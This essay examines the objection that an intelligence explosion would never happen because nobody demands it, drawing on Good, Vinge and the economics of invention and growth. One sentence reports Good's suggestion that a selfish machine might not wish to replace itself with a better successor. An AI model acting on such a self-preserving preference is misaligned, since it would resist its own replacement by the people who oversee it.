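# Would an Intelligence Explosion Happen if Nobody Needed It?

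## The objection and its premises

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change outruns human control or understanding. Most people who expect one think that machines more intelligent than humans will bring it about through an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which machines repeatedly design better machines and soon far exceed human capability. Sceptics usually object on technical grounds. They doubt that a machine can think at all, or they expect each improvement to take more effort than the one before. Someone who raises the objection from need, by contrast, can grant that an intelligence explosion is technically possible. On this view, technology arises to meet demand, and nobody demands what they cannot comprehend, so nobody would start or sustain an incomprehensible explosion of intelligence.

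### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that machines might surpass their makers is older than the term "intelligence explosion". Alan Turing, in a 1951 passage listed in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), expected thinking machines to exceed human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

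Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than human engineers can, and a better machine would presumably be a better designer too. Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and describes the process as a succession of generations of machines, each of which creates more intelligent machines.

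Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His word "need" is easy to misread here. The sentence is about the end of a task: people would no longer have to invent anything, because machines would do it for them. It does not follow that people need the machine. (Good did believe something close to that, and tied human survival to building the machine early, but that is a separate claim with separate grounds.)

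The definition guarantees that the machine could design a better one, but the argument does not show that it would. For the explosion to happen, somebody must also set the machine to work and pay for the parts, or the machine must start the task unprompted. Anyone who thinks that nobody would want the result can raise the objection from need here.

Good's earlier versions partly close the gap. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) already describes people putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, after which they hand over all the problems of science and technology and no longer have to work. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives more detail. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and, for a small percentage more,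 one with that of the baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a successor that is larger and far more economical. Humans therefore request the decisive step, and they have an ordinary economic reason to do so.

In his 1962 essay, Good guessed at the date, 1978, which was badly wrong. He also gave a very high estimate of the cost, but called it "cheap at the price" because he expected giant strides every month on problems such as those of medicine. The essay shows that he was already thinking about why someone would buy such a machine, and he placed the famous passage of 1965 in a section on the machines and their value. He also noticed that the machine itself might lack a motive. A selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, he wrote, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

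### Vinge's singularity

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and asked what would come after it. He names four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is artificial intelligence in the usual sense, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier.

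Whichever comes first, Vinge expects progress to speed up once a greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and to produce still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. In his evolutionary analogy, animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would have roughly the same advantage over us that we have over other animals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

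Vinge describes the singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As evidence that people could not see past it, he cites writers of "hard" science fiction like himself, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. These writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations used to carry them millions of years ahead, but now ended in the unknowable in the near future.

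Besides this claim about forecasting, Vinge made one about minds. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that, which he found hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of it would add up to any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He expected that world to have many niches for machines of about human ability, and thought that in the best case people might live indefinitely. So Vinge did not treat everything behind the opaque wall as unknowable, and in 1998 other writers debated how much of it would really be beyond comprehension.

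In an aside in the paper, Vinge said that without superhuman intelligence, there would be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Technology could pile up faster than people find a use for it, which is close to the worry behind the objection from need. But he was describing what would happen if no singularity occurred. He thought that if one was possible, competition would bring it about.

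### The objection in four steps

Set out in order, the objection runs:

1. People develop a technology only where there is demand for it.
2. People demand only what they can understand.
3. An intelligence explosion would be incomprehensible to people.
4. Therefore nobody will pursue an intelligence explosion, or one that has begun will stall.

A literature search found no canonical statement of this argument. The four steps are a reconstruction from different authors, most of whom had other purposes. The third step comes from Vinge, who believed that the singularity was coming. Few economists had looked at the subject, although they might seem the natural people to put the argument together. The economist Wim Naudé cites a 2020 survey by Trammell and Korinek, who found that their profession had given the singularity "little direct attention".

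Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Ascended Economy?* makes the argument closest to the premise about demand. It considers "stable loops", groups of companies that would keep one another in business without serving any human customer. The first companies must sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company serves human demand directly or indirectly. Nobody demands a closed loop, so no company would finance one except by accident. (The essay's example of an accident is a pair of bidding algorithms that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.) A sufficiently rich person could pay for a loop but would have no obvious reason to. This reasoning doesn't depend on comprehension, since a loop that everyone understood perfectly would still fail for lack of demand.

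An older book, Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), comes closer to the full objection. Stent, a molecular biologist, predicted the end of progress. According to side-by-side reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, he argued that progress limits itself. Economic security weakens the will to master the world, and once people have overcome hunger, cold and disease, further research becomes less and less useful to them. Meanwhile, science grows more abstract, its findings lose their meaning for people, and interest in probing further weakens. In this account, both lack of need and lack of understanding slow research.

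However, Stent was writing about the arts and sciences in general, and Vinge notes that Stent explicitly named the development of transhuman intelligence as enough to break his projections. So although Stent's argument is the objection's closest precursor, it doesn't support the objection's claim about transhuman intelligence. Dickerson also replied that a scholar of hunting who lived just before the invention of agriculture would have seen little use in writing, and could not have pictured how anyone would find the time to develop metalworking. Farming then produced a surplus that supported full-time artisans, and technology began. People at one stage are poor judges of what people at the next will want, so we should be cautious about concluding that nobody will develop something because nobody can picture a use for it.

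The four steps also do not quite connect. The premise about demand concerns technologies, which people make and others buy or commission, but an intelligence explosion is a process. A process can occur without anyone demanding it, as traffic congestion did when people bought cars for ordinary reasons. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the objection must add that an explosion can occur only if someone demands the explosion itself, and that demand for each successive machine, for what that machine can do, would not be enough. The objection depends mostly on this added assumption, which is much less obvious than the premises people usually state.

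The premise about understanding must hold for everyone who can pay, since a single government or company with enough money and a willingness to go without understanding would be a significant exception. The premise is also ambiguous, because "understand" may refer to how a machine works or to what the buyer gets from it. Good recognized this difference. He thought we would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its own designers did not fully follow the logic of its decision, and he still expected such machines to be useful.

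### Need, want and demand

The shorter, everyday version of the objection is that nobody needs a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds. This wording combines several ideas that are worth separating.

A need is something a person or group must have to avoid serious harm or reach a stated end, whether or not they want it or can pay for it. A want is a desire, and people can want things that do them no good. Demand is the willingness and ability to pay for something at a given price. Derived demand is demand for something because it helps produce something else that people want.

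A man with dangerously high blood pressure but no symptoms needs a certain drug because he will probably have a stroke without it. He feels well and dislikes pills, so he does not want it, and he could not pay for it anyway. His demand is therefore zero, even though his need is very serious. If his doctor persuades him, he will want the drug, but he still adds nothing to demand until he or an insurer can find the money. Once somebody pays, the manufacturer orders a chemical ingredient from a supplier, and that order is derived demand. The payment for the patient's treatment helps fund the ingredient, even though he has never heard of it.

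Needing a product does not bring it to market unless someone will pay for it, so humanity's need for a superintelligence, or lack of one, is weak evidence of whether anyone will build it. A firm may also have excellent reasons to buy something that no final customer understands, as long as the customer wants the product it helps to make. The chain of companies in Slate Star Codex's argument is a chain of this derived demand. If a machine that designs better machines can join such a chain by making some ordinary product cheaper or better, the premise about demand does not rule it out.

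Three terms recur in the old dispute over whether technology follows demand. Endogenous progress is technological progress that an economic model explains by people's choices, such as spending on research. Exogenous progress is progress that a model takes as given. Autonomous technology is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of what people choose or need. An economist who treats progress as exogenous leaves its causes out of the model but need not believe that technology is autonomous.

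Anyone who accepts the premise about demand has to reject the idea that technology is autonomous. But accepting that progress is endogenous does not establish the premise, because the choices that drive research may include a scientist's curiosity or a government's fear of a rival as well as a customer's order.

### Three conclusions

Step (4) and the everyday slogan together cover three conclusions: an intelligence explosion will never start, it will start and then stop, or it may happen but is not needed. People often switch between these conclusions, though each requires different evidence.

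The claim that an intelligence explosion will never start is a prediction about people who still understand their machines fairly well. For the claim to hold, buyers would have to foresee that later machines will be incomprehensible and be put off by that. Good imagines an order for a larger and more economical machine, and buyers might plausibly start the process this way without thinking about its later stages.

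The claim that an explosion will start and then stop is about the later rounds. By then the products may have become too strange for anyone to want, which makes the premise about understanding more plausible than at the outset. But it also becomes harder to say whose demand counts. In Good's 1959 version, people have by this time handed all of science and technology over to machines. The process stalls for lack of human demand only if each new generation of machines still depends on fresh human payment and people stop paying early enough to matter. Vinge thought the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", which would leave customers very little time to stop paying.

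The claim that an intelligence explosion may happen but is not needed is a judgement about harms and ends, not a prediction. Sales figures cannot prove or disprove it, because people with high blood pressure may go without a drug they need, and shops sell many things that nobody needs. A person can consistently believe that humanity does not need a superintelligence and that some company will build one anyway.

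## Whether demand explains past inventions

The objection from need starts from the historical premise that people develop a technology only where there is demand for it. Economists have tested similar claims since the 1950s. They use the term demand-pull for the view that invention follows what buyers want, and technology-push for the view that it follows what science and earlier technology make possible. The premise is stricter than demand-pull because it rules out any invention made without demand. Someone who accepts demand-pull can believe that bigger markets attract more inventors and still accept that some inventions appear with no market at all.

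### Patents and investment

The economist Jacob Schmookler built the classic case for demand-pull by counting patents. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) reported early findings on railroads, farming, paper making and petroleum refining from his study of American patents between 1836 and 1957. He published the full argument in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), which includes the example of the horseshoe. Americans patented more and more horseshoe improvements until about the end of the nineteenth century, then lost interest as engines replaced horses. Schmookler attributed the decline to the shrinking market, since nothing suggested that horseshoes had become harder to improve.

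He also searched the histories of several hundred important inventions in the four industries to find what had prompted each one. Most of the histories didn't include this information. In those that did, the prompt was usually a costly problem or a chance to make a profit, and he found no clear case in which it was a scientific discovery.

Before retesting Schmookler's theory, Scherer (1982) sets out its two assumptions in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, so inventors can turn to whatever pays. The second is that a larger market draws more invention, partly because a successful invention earns more there, and partly because more people work in the activity, so an inventive person is more likely to run into a problem that needs solving.

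The main test compared industries. Schmookler counted patents on capital goods, the equipment firms buy to produce something else, and assigned each patent to the industry that would use the equipment. His data covered up to 23 industries, including sugar, glass, tobacco and railroads, for various periods between 1936 and 1950. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the differences in patenting. The relation was nearly proportional, so an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents, whether its own engineers, its suppliers or independent inventors took them out. The link was strongest when he compared investment with patent applications two years later.

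When Schmookler sorted patents by the industry that produced them, using a different sample of large corporations, sales accounted for only about 43 percent of the differences in patenting. He attributed the drop to the state of knowledge. Chemical and electronics firms invented more per dollar of sales than other firms because they drew on rich and growing sciences. So even Schmookler, the strongest advocate of demand-pull, thought that knowledge largely determined who did the inventing, while demand determined which users the inventions were for.

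Schmookler had studied only 23 industries, and old ones such as clothing, lumber and paper were overrepresented. Scherer therefore took 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received in 1976 and 1977, and had four students with technical training read them to identify which industry would use each invention. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54 percent of the differences in patents on capital goods. For new industrial materials, Scherer's measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 percent. The two-year lag between investment and patents also disappeared. Scherer thought this might be due to chance, or that corporate inventors might anticipate demand.

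So demand and invention are linked, but the link is weaker than Schmookler believed, and weaker still for some kinds of invention. Scherer excluded 34 percent of the patents because their uses were too broad to tie to any identifiable group of industries. A machine that can design other machines would surely have been excluded too, so we can learn little from his results about such inventions.

Neither economist could be sure which way the causation ran. Firms may invest heavily because someone has just invented better equipment.

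### How the innovation surveys counted needs

In the 1960s, other researchers tried to settle the matter by asking where particular innovations had come from. Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis interviewed people at American firms about 567 successful innovations. According to Chidamber and Kon's review, *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (1993), the primary factor was recognition of a technical opportunity in 21 percent of cases, market factors in 45 percent and manufacturing factors in 30 percent. Myers and Marquis added the last two and concluded that three-quarters of the innovations were responses to demand.

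Two American government agencies reached opposite conclusions at about the same time. In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense traced some twenty weapon systems back through about 700 research events. Over 90 percent of these were technological rather than scientific, nearly all were aimed at a defence need, and well under 1 percent came from basic research with no purpose in view. The National Science Foundation then paid for a study called TRACES, which followed five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill. About 70 percent of the key events it traced were research with no practical aim. Much of the disagreement arises because Hindsight looked back roughly twenty years and TRACES roughly fifty. Most of the work in the last twenty years before a product appears is aimed at a known need, but much of the work in the thirty years before that is not.

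The survey results still persuaded many people that demand governs innovation, until Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies most often cited for that view. They judged the findings seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. They mainly objected that the researchers had defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included many other influences and bore little resemblance to demand as economists understand it.

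People have endless wants and needs, so an investigator can always find a need behind a successful product. Chidamber and Kon report a stricter test, proposed by Mowery and Rosenberg. To show that demand caused an innovation, a researcher must show that the demand curve facing the firm had shifted, meaning that buyers had become willing to buy more at the same price. The manufacturing cases in the Myers and Marquis survey show why this matters. Suppose an engineer at a glassworks notices that a furnace wastes fuel and designs a better one. The firm can now sell glass at a lower price, so it sells more. Customers would always have bought that much glass at that price, so the firm's capabilities have changed but demand has not. If the furnace still counts as a response to demand, then "demand" means any useful purpose, and the premise that inventions respond to demand is true of nearly every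 invention and tells us nothing about any of them.

Most of the surveys also looked only at successes. A product that sold well must have met some demand, so the finding is close to a tautology, as Chidamber and Kon point out. A British study called SAPPHO tried to avoid this problem by pairing each success with a failure. However, both members of a pair had to compete for the same market, which tended to exclude novel inventions because they had no established market. Members of another British group, led by John Langrish, gave one another identical sets of facts about an innovation and could not agree on where it had originated.

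The failures themselves are awkward for the premise. Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. Many of those firms presumably developed something that too few people wanted, which is development without demand. A defender of the premise can reply that the firms wrongly expected demand. That seems fair, but it changes the premise to require only that somebody with money believes buyers will come.

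According to a summary of their article, Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand is clearly necessary for innovation but not sufficient, and they objected to the exclusive attention that others paid to it. By innovation they meant mainly products that succeed in a market. It is hard to see how a product could do that without buyers, so this part of the premise is secure. But it doesn't follow that anyone must want a thing before someone invents it. In *On User Needs and Need Determination*, Teubal and Twiss (1979) argue that because an innovation usually involves a new product, it comes before its own market and demand curve. They see innovations as responses to needs vaguer than anything a market could express. Their view still ties invention to human purposes, but not to demand in the economist's sense.

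### Needs that had to wait for science

Nathan Rosenberg, in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), argued against Schmookler that inventions have not met the most urgent and lasting demands first, as they should have if demand were enough to produce them. People have always wanted cures for infectious diseases, and the rich have always been able to pay for them. For centuries they paid physicians and got very little for their money, because effective treatment required bacteriology, which did not yet exist. Demand for a cure was probably as intense in 1650 as in 1900, so it cannot explain why the cures arrived when they did.

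Rosenberg made the same point about fuel. As wood grew expensive in Britain, every industry that burned it had a reason to switch to coal, but they switched at very different times, depending largely on the chemistry of each process. The switch was fairly easy where the fuel did not touch the product, as in boiling salt. Ironmasters had to wait much longer because impurities in coal spoiled the iron.

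Kline and Rosenberg (1986), in *An Overview of Innovation*, argue more generally that a successful innovation has to meet a market need and be technically feasible. The laws of thermodynamics set an absolute limit on an engine's efficiency, however much drivers would pay for a better one. Current metallurgy sets a tighter limit by capping the temperatures at which many machines can run, and engineers raise that cap only slowly.

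Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories*, tried to explain how engineers choose among the options that remain. He borrowed the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a shared model of what a technology is and which problems are worth solving, together with the scientific principles and materials for solving them. Engineers working within a paradigm make steady improvements along a few dimensions, a path he called a trajectory. In microelectronics, the paradigm was the semiconductor chip, and the trajectory led to smaller, faster and cheaper components.

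Dosi thought that demand-pull theories could not explain why one paradigm appears at a particular time and another doesn't. A buyer in 1940 who wanted better calculating equipment could not have asked for an integrated circuit. In his account, new paradigms come mostly from scientific advances and from institutions willing to support uncertain work. Markets then help select among the candidates and, once a paradigm is in place, affect how fast engineers develop it. Buyers were important to the early chip industry, but the industry also relied on semiconductor physics that was already available. The American military wanted small, reliable electronics for its missiles, and Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first integrated circuits in response, without direct government funding for the work.

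This division of labour is a problem for the objection. The premise would support it best if buyers had to ask for a new kind of machine before anyone worked on it, but on Dosi's account buyers usually can't ask that early.

### Better evidence from drugs and energy

Later economists looked for changes in demand that inventors could not have caused. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found one in the ageing of the American population. Before turning to the data, they built a small model of how demand and science combine.

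In the model, each type of drug has one leading version, which earns a yearly profit π in proportion to the size of its market. Firms may spend money looking for something better, and δ stands for the number of new drugs they can expect per dollar of research. They keep joining the search until the value of owning the leading drug, V, only just covers the expected cost of finding one, so V = 1/δ. The owner also faces the risk that a rival will overtake it. If new drugs arrive at a rate of n per year and the interest rate is r, the return on owning the drug must satisfy rV = π − nV. Putting the two equations together gives

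n = δπ − r,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose the leading drug earns $100 million a year, a new one costs $1 billion to find on average, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Then n is 0.05, or one new drug every twenty years. If the market doubles, n rises to 0.15, or about one every seven years. If instead the science gets twice as hard, so that a new drug costs $2 billion to find, n falls to zero and nobody does the research, even though patients are willing to pay as much as before.

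Because δ multiplies π, the outcome depends on both scientific opportunity and demand. Acemoglu and Linn accept that differences in δ might matter so much that market size had little effect, and they treat this as an empirical question.

Acemoglu and Linn measured how the use of each category of drug varied with age, then held that pattern fixed to calculate how each market changed as the baby-boom generation aged and incomes changed. New drugs can't affect how many people were born decades earlier, so this method largely removes the worry that good products create their own markets. A 1 percent increase in the potential market went with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and with 4 to 6 percent more drugs containing active ingredients never before sold in the United States. New drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales, because a 1 percent rise in the potential market seems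 to go with a rise of about 4 percent in the actual one. Companies also seemed to anticipate these changes, since development takes so long that they must have begun responding 10 to 20 years before the market changed.

These results strongly support demand-pull, and they also show that demand is different from need. Acemoglu and Linn cite Michael Kremer, who argues that there is too little research on malaria because the people who suffer from it can't pay much. Research is thin despite the enormous need, as one would expect if paying customers steer it. On the other hand, they mention Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina after a clinical trial revealed an unexpected side effect. The firm was looking for a market, but the one it found was different from the one it had in mind.

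Energy provides a second test, because oil prices jumped in the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with inventors. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to see how inventors responded. He also measured the quality of the knowledge they had to build on, using how often later patents cited the patents of a given year. Patents cite the earlier patents they draw on, so frequently cited work was probably useful. Both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strong positive effects on patenting. Popp (2015), in *Energy and Environmental Technology*, reports that over the long run, a 10 percent rise in energy prices led to 3.5 percent more energy patents, with an average delay of 3.71 years.

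In a 1999 draft of the same study, whose price estimates differ from the published ones, Popp found that changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8 percent in an average year, while changes in energy prices moved it by 3.4 percent. Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of the fields had peaked in the late 1970s, while prices were still rising. Popp attributes this to the easier ideas running out. He also suspected that some of the first wave of patents, particularly in new energy sources, were for ideas that engineers already had "off the shelf" and brought out when high prices made them worth selling. If he is right, demand prompted the patents, but some of the inventing had happened earlier.

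Demand affects the direction of invention even more visibly than the amount. Before 1990, American law required new coal-fired power plants to install equipment capable of removing 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Plants gained nothing by doing better, so inventors worked on making the equipment cheaper. A 1990 law introduced tradable permits, which made every extra ton removed worth money, and Popp found that inventors then worked on removing more of the gas. For cars and energy technology, Popp (2020) cites a finding that a 10 percent higher fuel price is associated with about 10 percent more low-emission patents and 7 percent fewer fossil-fuel ones. As with malaria, demand is smaller than the need, and Popp adds that prices alone do not bring enough of this research because much of the benefit of lower emissions goes to people other than the buyer.

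In a more recent working paper, *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2023), Dugoua and Gerarden studied which inventors respond to prices. They used the shale boom, which made natural gas persistently cheaper in North America than elsewhere. Cheap gas makes clean electricity less profitable, so the boom works as an experiment on the incentive to invent clean technology. They found that most of the response to higher gas prices comes from people who already invent clean technology, and that newcomers account for a smaller share of the response than they usually do of clean patents. This is some evidence against Schmookler's first assumption. If the ability to invent were as flexible as he thought, we might expect high prices to draw more people in from other fields.

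Market demand also has less influence on basic research than on patents. Popp found that energy prices and policy had little effect on the number of scientific publications about alternative energy, whereas government research money increased it. The government was paying for knowledge that no customer had ordered and whose full effect on patents might take well over a decade to appear. If this funding counts as demand, the premise covers anything a funder chooses to support, including research whose use the funder cannot see.

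### Inventions that came before their uses

The historian George Basalla, in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), used the motor car to argue against the idea that inventions answer needs, since no shortage of horses had prompted it. Jared Diamond gives a longer account in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). When Nikolaus Otto built his first gas engine in the 1860s, people had relied on horses for thousands of years, had recently acquired railways, and were not demanding a replacement. The engine was weak, heavy and about seven feet tall, and engineers needed some two decades to make one light enough to drive a bicycle. Cars remained expensive toys for years after that, and Diamond writes that the First World War convinced armies they needed trucks.

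Thomas Edison built his phonograph in 1877 and soon published a list of ten possible uses. Dictation came first, and music was lower down, along with talking clocks and recordings of dying people's last words. Diamond recounts that Edison later sold the machine for office dictation, objected when others turned it into a jukebox, and took about twenty years to accept that its main use was to play music.

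The laser is closer to a pure product of science. Theodore Maiman operated the first one in 1960, and an assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Charles Townes, who had helped work out the theory, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories were at first reluctant to patent it because light had never mattered to the telephone business. Most long-distance communication now travels as laser light through optical fibres. Although the laser had no market at first, the American military was already funding research on it in the hope of using it for weapons and communications.

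High-fructose corn syrup is less famous but better documented. Chidamber and Kon describe a history by Casey, who followed the scientific and commercial records from 1932 to 1972. There was obvious demand for the syrup, which gave American food companies a cheaper domestic substitute for sugar. But Casey found that it came from medical research on how cells process sugars, and that none of the researchers had been looking for a sweetener.

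These cases count more against the everyday objection that nobody needs the thing than against the premise about demand. Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*, a blog summary, quotes a passage that calls the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention "simultaneously a platitude and a falsehood". The passage points to iPods and botox, which rich societies invented without any pressing necessity. Plenty of people were still willing to pay for both. Edison and the early car makers also hoped to sell their machines, even if they were wrong about the buyers.

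A defender of the premise can also say that people in 1877 would have paid for recorded music if anyone had offered it, and that Edison failed to notice this demand. This is probably true, but it doesn't help the objection. Edison misjudged the demand for about twenty years even though he had a working phonograph, and predictions of demand for a machine that does not yet exist are likely to be worse.

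Melvin Kranzberg, another historian of technology, turned the proverb around. His second law, published in 1986, is that "invention is the mother of necessity". He meant that an innovation usually requires further technical advances before it is fully effective, which is more specific than the common reading that new products create new wants. The textbook example is the flying shuttle, which let weavers in eighteenth-century Britain work faster than spinners could supply them. The resulting shortage of yarn made a spinning machine valuable. There was demand at each step, and the previous invention had created much of it. An intelligence explosion could draw on this kind of demand, with each machine making the next one worth buying.

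### How much of the premise survives

Demand affects how much people invent and what they invent, within the limits of the science and technique of the time. The drug and energy studies are good evidence for this because their design makes other explanations of the results unlikely. The objection is therefore right that inventors respond to markets. Malaria research shows that a lack of paying customers can slow a field for decades, and if nobody would pay for machines beyond a certain level of intelligence, we should expect research on them to slow too.

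But the claim that invention responds to changes in demand is much weaker than the claim that it occurs only where demand exists. Acemoglu and Linn measured how invention changes when a market grows or shrinks by a few percent, and Popp did the same for prices. Neither measured what happens without demand, and the nearest cases, such as cell biology before corn syrup, suggest that some inventive work goes on anyway. At most, the record supports the claim that invention requires somebody with money, whether a firm, a ministry or an enthusiast, to expect the work to be worth paying for, though they may be wrong about its use, as Edison was.

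Under this weaker premise, the objector must show that no funder would expect to gain from the next machine in the series, at any point before the explosion is under way. Saying that the public has not asked for a superintelligence is no longer enough. Schmookler's railroads suggest that ruling out such funders may be hard. Companies bought better rails, brakes and couplings as each became available, and those purchases added up to a century of progress.

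## Where progress comes from in economic growth models

Schmookler studied invention industry by industry, whereas growth theorists ask why output per person in a whole economy keeps rising for a century or more. The growth theorists' answers matter to the objection from need because economists use their equations to work out whether machines that do research could set off an explosion.

### Solow's unexplained progress

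Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) describes an economy in which people save a fixed share of their income and invest it in capital such as machines and buildings. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines keeps growing. Eventually replacement absorbs all the savings, and output per worker stops rising. A higher saving rate makes such an economy richer but cannot keep output per worker rising indefinitely.

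In Solow's 1956 model, only better technology can keep output per worker growing in the long run. Technology improves at a steady rate that the model doesn't explain, so progress is exogenous. In 1957, Solow estimated that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949, so his model left the largest source of that growth unexplained.

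Demand has almost no role in these models. Solow assumed that people either consume or invest everything the economy produces, so goods never go unsold. He set the question of demand aside, so this isn't evidence against the premise about demand. Most later growth theorists kept his assumption, which limits what we can learn from their models about an economy that runs short of buyers.

### Arrow's learning by doing

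Kenneth Arrow tried to explain part of what Solow had taken as given. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), he started from a pattern in aircraft production: the labour needed to build an airframe was inversely proportional to the cube root of the number built so far. The eighth airframe took half as much labour as the first, and the sixty-fourth took a quarter. He also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2 percent a year for fifteen years with no significant new investment. In Arrow's model, investment builds experience because people face new problems with each new machine.

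Demand matters in this model because a manufacturer that sells no airframes learns nothing about making them. But an airline orders the eighth airframe because it wants an aircraft, not to make the ninth cheaper. The knowledge is a by-product, and later customers and rival manufacturers get much of the benefit for free. Arrow concluded that firms would invest less than is best for society because they ignore what others learn from them.

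Arrow's airframe example counts against the assumption that an intelligence explosion would happen only if somebody demanded the explosion itself. Ordinary orders for airframes lowered their cost over a long period, without any customer having to demand the reduction.

### Romer's research for profit

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer put deliberate research into the model. Firms hire researchers to design new capital goods, patent the designs, and charge manufacturers more than the goods cost to make. They fund the research because they expect this profit. Demand for research therefore depends on manufacturers' demand for capital goods, which in turn depends on consumers' demand for finished products.

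Romer's argument depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. A patent stops other firms from selling a design, but any researcher can still study it. Each discovery therefore makes all later researchers more productive, and the inventor earns nothing for that benefit. Like Arrow, Romer found that markets would pay for too little research.

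He did not claim that everyone who contributes to progress responds to the market. A university scientist with a government grant may pay no attention to it. He noted that academic research produced the early understanding of electromagnetism, and that firms seeking profit later used it to develop the videocassette recorder.

### Jones and the rising cost of ideas

Romer's equations imply that an economy with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argues that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this prediction. The number of American scientists and engineers in research grew about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, yet growth did not speed up. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) similarly points out that education and research intensity had both risen, but American income per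 person kept fluctuating around the same long-run trend.

Jones proposed a more general research equation, which in its simplest form is

growth of A per unit of time = θ × S^λ × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The left-hand side is the absolute increase in A, not the percentage increase. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ shows how existing technology affects further research. It is positive if earlier discoveries provide useful tools, and may be negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas. Romer's version sets both exponents to 1, and Jones argued that φ must be below 1.

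When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth, so the number of researchers must keep rising to keep growth steady. If it rises by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/(1 − φ) percent a year. With λ = 0.9, φ = 0.2 and n = 1, technology grows by about 1.1 percent a year, and lowering φ to −0.5 reduces this to 0.6 percent.

Stronger demand can raise the share of the population that does research, which speeds up progress for a while. But that share cannot rise forever, so in Jones's model the long-run growth rate depends on population growth. Stronger demand makes the economy permanently richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate. Population matters because ideas are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) explains that in models built on ideas, a change in population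 generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

A larger market may also spread research more thinly. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) gives the example of contraceptives. A bigger market supports more types, which makes the average customer better off, but firms must then pay to improve each type. Total research spending rises, while the growth rate may stay the same or fall. Acemoglu and Linn's drug results are compatible with this, because their study did not measure whether medicine as a whole advanced faster.

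### Chosen under incentives

In endogenous growth models, progress comes from choices that depend on expected profits, the cost of researchers and the interest rate. The models therefore don't confirm that technology appears when there is demand for it. The economy may not supply a technology even when people need it, as the neglect of malaria shows.

Conversely, people often benefit from research that they neither requested nor paid for. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites choice experiments in which the value consumers got from AI chatbots, beyond what they paid, was substantially greater than the firms' revenues. So endogenous growth theory supports the claim that incentives matter, but it gives no reason to think that the results of research match what anyone requested.

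Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) extended the theory to cover the direction of research as well as the amount. In his model, firms choose whether to invent machines for skilled or unskilled workers. Machines for the larger group have more potential users, which gives firms a reason to invent for that group. But the smaller group's products sell at higher prices, which makes inventing for that group more attractive. If firms can easily replace one kind of worker with the other, the number of users matters more than the higher prices.

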